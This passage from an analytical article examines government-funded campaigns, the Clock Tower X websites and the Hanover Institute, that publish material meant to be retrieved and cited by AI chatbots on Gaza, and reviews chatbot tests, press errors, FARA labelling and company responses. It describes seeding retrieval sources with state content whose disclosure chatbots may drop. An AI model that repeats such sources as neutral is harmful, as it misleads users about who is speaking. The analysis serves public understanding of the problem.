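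His statement also doesn't mention chatbots, and Piro's agreement doesn't say that its work for Israel is meant to influence them. But in July, Rosenberg had promoted AI Story Optimization on LinkedIn, warning that if AI models don't understand a company's story, "they'll tell someone else's." That promotion, the question headlines, the llms.txt file and the use of res.ai leave little doubt that Hanover was meant at least partly to influence chatbots.

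### What the site said about its funding

Hanover originally claimed to have no external funding, according to Porath. It is unclear when that claim disappeared. By 14 August, when Politico published its report, a notice at the bottom of the site said that Piro distributed the material on behalf of Havas and LAPAM.

By about a week later, the site also had a much fuller statement. The Jerusalem Post found that Hanover described itself as government-funded, gave Piro's FARA registration number and said that it therefore did not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Hanover asked readers to judge its work by its sources and methods. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* also noted that the About page did not hide the site's affiliations.

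The Guardian could not find a legal entity with Hanover's name in any jurisdiction. The site listed no address or staff, and its terms of use referred to the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without naming the state. Hanover argued that it omitted bylines because findings should be judged by their sources and the subject attracts harassment. Harassment is a real concern, but without bylines, no named researcher can answer questions about Hanover's methods, such as how it decided which claims in a video were contested.

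### Conflicting tests

Three news outlets reported tests of whether chatbots used Hanover's pages.

| Tester | Published | Questions | Used Hanover | Did not use Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 14 August | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Not given |
| The Jerusalem Post | By 21 August | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
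| Novara Media | 21 August | Questions similar to those in the first test | None | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

The Jerusalem Post and Calcalist both credit the first test to Politico, but Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) attributes it to Piro. Politico's newsletter refers to itself as "PI", which Novara may have mistaken for an abbreviation of Piro. If Piro had run the test, the only evidence about ChatGPT would come from a contractor with an interest in a positive result.

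The citations that Politico found almost certainly came from retrieval. The reports had been online for eight days at most, far too little time for a company to train a model on them and release it. The citations appeared quickly for a new website. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, no AI search platform cited posts on a self-hosted blog within a week.

The Jerusalem Post's question gave Hanover a very good chance of being cited, because it nearly repeats the title of one of the site's reports, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" According to the newspaper, Perplexity "relied heavily" on Hanover in its answer. That suggests Perplexity did more than link to the site, but the newspaper doesn't quote the answer, so readers can't check which points came from Hanover. Claude and Gemini did not cite Hanover despite the similar wording. Grok used no sources at all, so its result doesn't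 show whether its search would have found the site.

Novara's result doesn't disprove the other two. Novara doesn't give its exact questions, and neither Novara nor the Post reports how many times it asked. With only a few tries, Novara could easily have missed a site that the chatbots cited occasionally. Perplexity or OpenAI may also have lowered the site's ranking after Politico's story, although neither is known to have done so.

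### The two campaigns compared

| | Clock Tower network | Hanover Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Clock Tower X, owned by Brad Parscale | Piro, owned by Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper |
| Budget | $46.5 million for all publicity; share for chatbots unknown | Probably $100,000; Piro also has a $900,000 order, mostly for video |
| Output | At least 11 websites, with hundreds of posts in ten months | One website, with 124 reports in its first nine days |
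| Disclosure | Notice on each page naming Clock Tower X and Israel | Notice naming Piro, Havas and LAPAM; later also a statement that the site is government-funded |
| Evidence of citation | Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, in Drop Site's tests | ChatGPT and Perplexity in Politico's test, and Perplexity in the Post's; none in Novara's |

Hanover published about 14 reports a day at first, while the Clock Tower sites together probably averaged no more than three posts a day. But comparing the two budgets is a poor way to judge value for money, because most of Clock Tower X's known spending went on text messages, advertising and consulting.

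Much of the confusion in the coverage is about money. In an article about Hanover, Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro had "received $900,000" for its work, which makes the site look nine times as expensive as the second work order suggests. The $900,000 is the value of an order, and when Piro registered on 2 June, it reported that it had not yet received anything from Havas.

Other news coverage confused the companies' roles. Gizmodo said Havas created Hanover's content, but Havas was the intermediary and Piro distributed the reports. YAC News's summary of both contracts could lead readers to think the Clock Tower network was responsible for ChatGPT's citations of Hanover.

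The Justice Department's records list a batch of Clock Tower X's articles under Piro's registration number, probably because of a filing mistake. The department received them on 14 July, more than three weeks before Hanover's first wave of reports. One was Compassion Pulse's *Europe's Gaza Plan Recognizes a Fundamental Reality* (2026), whose footer names Clock Tower X. A researcher who collected everything under Piro's number would attribute these articles to the wrong campaign.

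### After the exposure

Piro kept working on the campaign after Politico's report. Ashira Solomon registered to work on Piro's account on 19 August, and on 23 August the company filed 16 batches of material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It filed more on 26 and 31 August, after the Guardian had called Hanover a fake think tank, and batch number 60 on 4 September. If Hanover files every report, as it says it does, some of these batches must contain several.

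The filings are the latest firm evidence that the campaign was active. It is unclear whether the site is still publishing. The $100,000 order provided for only two monthly payments, so the work may have ended in September unless Israel renewed it. FARA would require Piro to disclose a new order.

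## News coverage and responses since July 2026

Drop Site News published its report on 28 July 2026, and outlets abroad picked it up within a day. Turkey's state-run news agency, Anadolu, put out a version the next morning, which the Lebanese site Libnanews reproduced as *Israel spent $46.5 million on a covert digital influence campaign to shape* (2026). Middle East Monitor published *Israel pays millions to ‘poison’ AI chatbots with Gaza propaganda, report finds* (2026) around midday, and the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, RT en Español, published *Israel gasta millones en una campaña para moldear respuestas de la IA* (2026) that afternoon. In Bangladesh, Naya Diganta's headline, *গাজা হত্যাকাণ্ড ঢাকতে এআই মগজধোলাই* (2026), described the campaign as AI "brainwashing" to cover up killings in Gaza.

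The American news program Democracy Now! covered the story on 30 July. A week later, tportal published a Croatian article, *Mogu li države 'otrovati' umjetnu inteligenciju?* (2026), whose title means "Can states 'poison' artificial intelligence?" Correio do Brasil ran a long Portuguese version on 14 August that misnamed Fact Signal as "FastSignal". Politico reported on the Hanover Institute the same day, and coverage began to combine the two stories. On 16 August, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Netanyahu "yeni savaş cephesi" demişti… İsrail'den sinsi yapay zeka hamlesi* (2026) was still about Clock Tower X. A day later, Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026) relied on Politico's report, and NoonPost explained both campaigns on 18 August.

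Responsible Statecraft had reported the contract ten months earlier, and three American outlets had written about the websites in the spring. Drop Site mainly added examples of chatbots citing the sites and a count of copies in Common Crawl.

Errors in these articles can also reach people who never read them, because chatbots retrieve news coverage. In the FDD study from late 2025, Anadolu appeared in answers to 37% of the questions about Gaza. Someone who asks a chatbot about Parscale's campaign could easily get Anadolu's account, including its mistakes.

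### Was the whole $46.5 million for chatbots?

Libnanews wrongly reported that Israel "spent" $46.5 million on a campaign to shape chatbots' answers. Israel had agreed to pay that sum, but $13.5 million was not due until August, September and October. The money also covered text messages, advertising and other publicity, and no known filing gives the share for chatbots.

Democracy Now! also made the second mistake, reporting a $46.5 million contract "for the project" of creating websites and blog posts. tportal described a digital operation worth $46.5 million.

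Drop Site's wording probably caused some of this. Drop Site wrote that Parscale had created the sites "as part of" a $46.5 million contract "to try and influence" chatbots. The last phrase correctly describes the purpose of the sites, but a reader could take it as the purpose of the whole contract. Yeni Akit avoided the problem by writing that the firm had set up websites under the contract in order to influence AI. NoonPost, whose language about Israel is openly hostile, gave one of the most careful accounts. It explained that the total combines several phases of the program and listed the contract's targets for other content and for impressions.

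### Was the campaign covert?

Anadolu called the campaign "covert", and Drop Site and Democracy Now! wrote that Parscale had been working "quietly". The campaign is not covert in the legal sense, because Clock Tower X registered as Israel's agent in September 2025, filed its contract, and names the State of Israel at the bottom of its pages. In a covert operation such as Russia's Doppelgänger, the organizers try to hide which government is behind it.

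The word is easier to defend as a description of what people see, because the sites look like independent projects and a chatbot can repeat their content without the disclosure notice. "Disclosed but easy to miss" would be accurate.

In a short article, RT en Español mentioned the notice on each page and added that chatbots do not always tell users who is behind the sites. Democracy Now! did not mention the notice. RT is not a neutral observer of state propaganda, but its article was more complete on this point.

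### Had anyone "trained" the chatbots?

The word "train" was in use long before Drop Site used it in a headline. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content* summarized reports from September 2025 as alleging that Israel had hired the firm "to train ChatGPT". Clock Tower X can publish pages that OpenAI may collect, but it can't train ChatGPT, because OpenAI chooses what its models learn from.

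Some of the later coverage went further than Drop Site's evidence supports. Naya Diganta said that false and biased information had easily got into the large language models themselves. Drop Site's evidence was the copies in Common Crawl and some answers that could equally have come from a search, and neither establishes this.

Calcalist described this better, writing that governments want to influence the sources AI systems use to generate answers. NoonPost also distinguished search from training, and concluded that proof of training would require more data than anyone had published by mid-August. It was less careful in putting the campaigns' output at "thousands of pages", since Drop Site had counted hundreds of posts on the Clock Tower sites and Hanover had published 124 reports.

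### The OECD's entries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. The monitor has two entries on Clock Tower X. A program wrote the summaries and the reasons for classifying each case, and both entries carry a warning not to report their content as the official view of the OECD or its members.

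The later entry, OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, covers the $46.5 million contract. It refers to chatbots' "training data being deliberately manipulated" and treats an effect on their answers as established. On that basis it classifies the case as an AI incident, which the OECD defines as an event in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm. The OECD calls a case an AI hazard when harm is plausible but has not happened. The published evidence fits the hazard category better, because it shows a few citations and no measured change in an answer.

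The OECD's earlier entry, *Israel Uses AI and Algorithms for Propaganda to Suppress Gaza Criticism* (19 December 2025), says that Israel hired Clock Tower X to use large language models to generate and amplify propaganda. This largely reverses the contract's clause on chatbots, which makes the models the target. The entry also asserts that the campaign had "directly led to harm", seven months before anyone published an example of a chatbot citing the sites.

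The mistakes are understandable because the program summarizes news articles, many of which already contained them. But an entry on an OECD website looks more authoritative than a news article, and a researcher who counts the monitor's incidents would count this campaign twice.

### Parscale's defense

Parscale gave his fullest public defense to the Washington Examiner in March 2026, before Drop Site's report. He told the newspaper, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," arguing that the firm's filings had disclosed the websites and the work. He also said that his team was correcting demonstrably false claims by Iran, and that making sure search and AI systems contain accurate information was "ethical and critical".

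His point about disclosure is strong. Reporters learned of the contract from his firm's filings, and the Examiner itself acknowledged that he and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents. China and other governments have been accused of working through front groups that never register.

The argument about accuracy is weaker. Sludge found that some of the material presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979. Israel is entitled to make that political argument, but it isn't a fact-check. Parscale was also talking about the war with Iran, so his statement doesn't address the later criticism of the sites' articles on Gaza, such as those on journalists and Hind Rajab.

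According to Axios, Parscale thought in 2025 that AI platforms relied mostly on anti-Israel information. The FDD study gave that complaint some support, at least regarding citations of Al Jazeera. Publishing material from the other side is a reasonable response to an imbalance, but it would be more convincing if the sites were labeled as presenting Israel's side.

### Israel's silence

Israel has said very little about the websites. Its embassy in Washington did not respond to the Examiner in March 2026, and its foreign ministry did not respond to Axios in April. The official who complained to Time in July spoke anonymously and was talking about Parscale's results in general.

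Israeli leaders have been much more open about the wider effort to influence foreign opinion. Yeni Akit wrote that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told pro-Israel influencers in September 2025 that social media was a new front in the war, and promised money for it. But the government has not explained why sites that speak for it look independent, or who checks what they publish.

### What the companies have said

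In October 2025 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that asks companies to answer allegations against them, wrote to six firms. Only TikTok replied. The other five firms' failure to reply is weak evidence of anything, partly because the center asked about AI tools that manipulate social media content, while the clause on chatbots was about websites.

| Party | Date | Response |
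|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 and March 2026 | No reply to the Resource Centre or the Washington Examiner |
| Google | October 2025 and March 2026 | No reply to the Resource Centre from its parent company; Google declined to comment to the Examiner |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Told the Examiner that it reviews cases where users see low-quality sources |
| Perplexity | July 2026 | Told Drop Site that its links let people read the original text |
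| Microsoft | None known | No known statement about the sites |
| Common Crawl | Late 2025 | General policy only, with no known statement about the sites |
| Havas | October 2025 | No reply to the Resource Centre |
| Market Brew | October 2025 and April 2026 | No reply to the Resource Centre; later told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly |

Anthropic's statement is the only one that describes corrective work. The company told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews instances of low-quality sources and tries to make them less likely in future. It did not promise to exclude the Clock Tower sites, and it is unclear whether they would count as low quality, since many of their articles have footnotes and correct English. A review of writing quality would not detect the more relevant problem, which is that a government pays for them.

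Drop Site had found Perplexity citing Allyvia. A Perplexity spokesperson, Beejoli Shah, replied that the product gives people citations and links to several sources so that they can draw their own conclusions, according to Correio do Brasil. Links are better than none, but they leave the checking to the user, and many people use a chatbot to avoid reading the sources. In Drop Site's example, the answer was the single word "Yes", so the user also had no reasoning to compare with the sources.

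Common Crawl's rules also offer little protection against the campaign. In a reply to The Atlantic, which had accused it of misleading publishers, Common Crawl said that it collects publicly accessible pages, follows robots.txt and complies with removal requests made in good faith. These rules let site owners keep their pages out of the archive, which Clock Tower X presumably does not want to do. A third party might ask Common Crawl to remove the sites as propaganda, but the archive would then have to apply the same test to RT, Voice of America and thousands of others.

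None of these companies appears to have publicly announced that it has blocked, labelled or demoted the Clock Tower sites. They could have done so without announcing it. Anthropic's statement describes continuing work of this kind, and search companies adjust their rankings all the time. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies have acted without new tests of the sites.

### FARA's labelling rule

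Under FARA, a registered agent who distributes informational material for a foreign government must include a "conspicuous statement" that names the agent and the government and tells readers that the Justice Department has more information on file. The agent must also send the department a copy of the material within 48 hours of first distributing it.

The wording of the Clock Tower footer meets these requirements. The footer's position is more debatable. The department's long-standing regulations call for a label at the beginning of printed material, but other material only has to be accompanied by the statement. A web page footer therefore appears to be enough, though an official could reasonably doubt that a notice at the end of a long article is conspicuous. Clock Tower X could remove that doubt by putting the notice at the top, where it already appears on some of the copies the firm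 files.

The firm appears to have missed the 48-hour deadline for a campaign email dated 22 April 2026. The Justice Department received the email on 29 May, more than a month after the deadline, though an earlier copy or a second mailing could explain the delay.

Congress added the labelling rule in 1942, when anyone who received a foreign agent's pamphlet also received the label printed on it. A chatbot can summarize a passage and leave out the footer containing the label. Clock Tower X has not broken the rule when this happens, because it labelled its page. The chatbot's provider has not broken it either, because FARA applies to people who act at a foreign government's request or under its direction or control, and Perplexity does not meet that definition just because its search engine finds Allyvia.

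The user may therefore not learn of Israel's role even if everyone complies. Clock Tower X could make this less likely by naming Israel in the text of each section, so that any passage a chatbot retrieved would include the disclosure. FARA doesn't require this, and a publisher that wants to look independent has little reason to do it voluntarily.

Chatbot companies could solve more of the problem. The filings are public and identify the sites, so a company could keep a list of websites run by registered agents and show the government's name beside any citation of them. This would treat Israel, Qatar and Japan alike, and nobody would have to judge which side of an argument is true. It would miss governments whose agents don't register, and it would not help with anything a model had learned in training.

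### Duties of chatbot providers

European law comes closer than FARA to regulating this. The EU's AI Act has rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and on marking AI-generated content. These rules cover the chatbot itself and do not require it to disclose who paid for a source.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to public debate, including risks from deliberate manipulation of their services. Google Search and Bing have been on the EU's list since 2023. A regulator could ask both companies how they deal with networks of government-funded sites, and perhaps also ask about AI answers built on those searches. But the duty is general, and the law doesn't prescribe a label for such sites.

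It is unclear whether anyone in Congress has turned FDD's proposals on citations and state-aligned media into a bill. Such a law would need a definition of state-aligned media that covers allies such as Israel as well as rivals.

### The critics

Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner in March that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He described a "blitz" that combined direct contact with Congress and the administration, propaganda aimed at the public, and secretive payments to influencers. He said he had never heard of any other lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results.

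Parscale's defense does not really address Holman's objection, which is to the campaign's scale and methods. A campaign can be lawful and disclosed and still be objectionable. Holman's claim that the step is new is harder to accept, because companies have paid for search optimization for decades and lobbying groups have the same incentive. It is more unusual for a government to hire a contractor to influence chatbots' answers and to say so in a public contract.

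In October, Porath criticized the campaign more broadly in +972 Magazine, an outlet very critical of Israel. He treats the websites as a new branch of *hasbara*, Israel's public diplomacy, and argues that chatbots are an attractive target because many people accept their answers as fact and use them to settle disputes. According to the article's introduction, Israel can no longer rely on traditional lobbying, but Holman includes direct lobbying among the methods he lists. The contracts fit Holman's account better, because they show Israel adding chatbots to its other publicity, and most of Clock Tower X's known spending went to other work.

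Porath's headline calls the effort a "flailing chatbot army", while Drop Site's says it is working. The headlines conflict less than they seem to, because a campaign can succeed in getting cited and still fail to improve Israel's reputation. Wullman wrote in August on the Israeli news site Ynet that the strategy may shape chatbots' answers even as Israel's standing with Americans continues to fall.

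Critics also question who controls the content. Piro has defended Hanover's reports as accurate and sourced. According to NoonPost, Hanover states on its funding page that its funder does not choose its subjects, review its drafts or approve its findings. This claim cannot be independently checked because the reports have no named authors who could confirm it. Clock Tower X has made no comparable claim of independence.

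### Official action

The US Justice Department has registered the people working on the two contracts, and has received and published their filings. No other official activity in the United States is known. NoonPost's August explainer, which covers the campaigns in detail, mentions no government inquiry.

Criminal charges over the labels would be unlikely. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and told the Justice Department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. Registering, filing contracts and labeling websites bear little resemblance to espionage. The department could still ask Clock Tower X, without going to court, to move its notice to the top of the page or to file its material on time.
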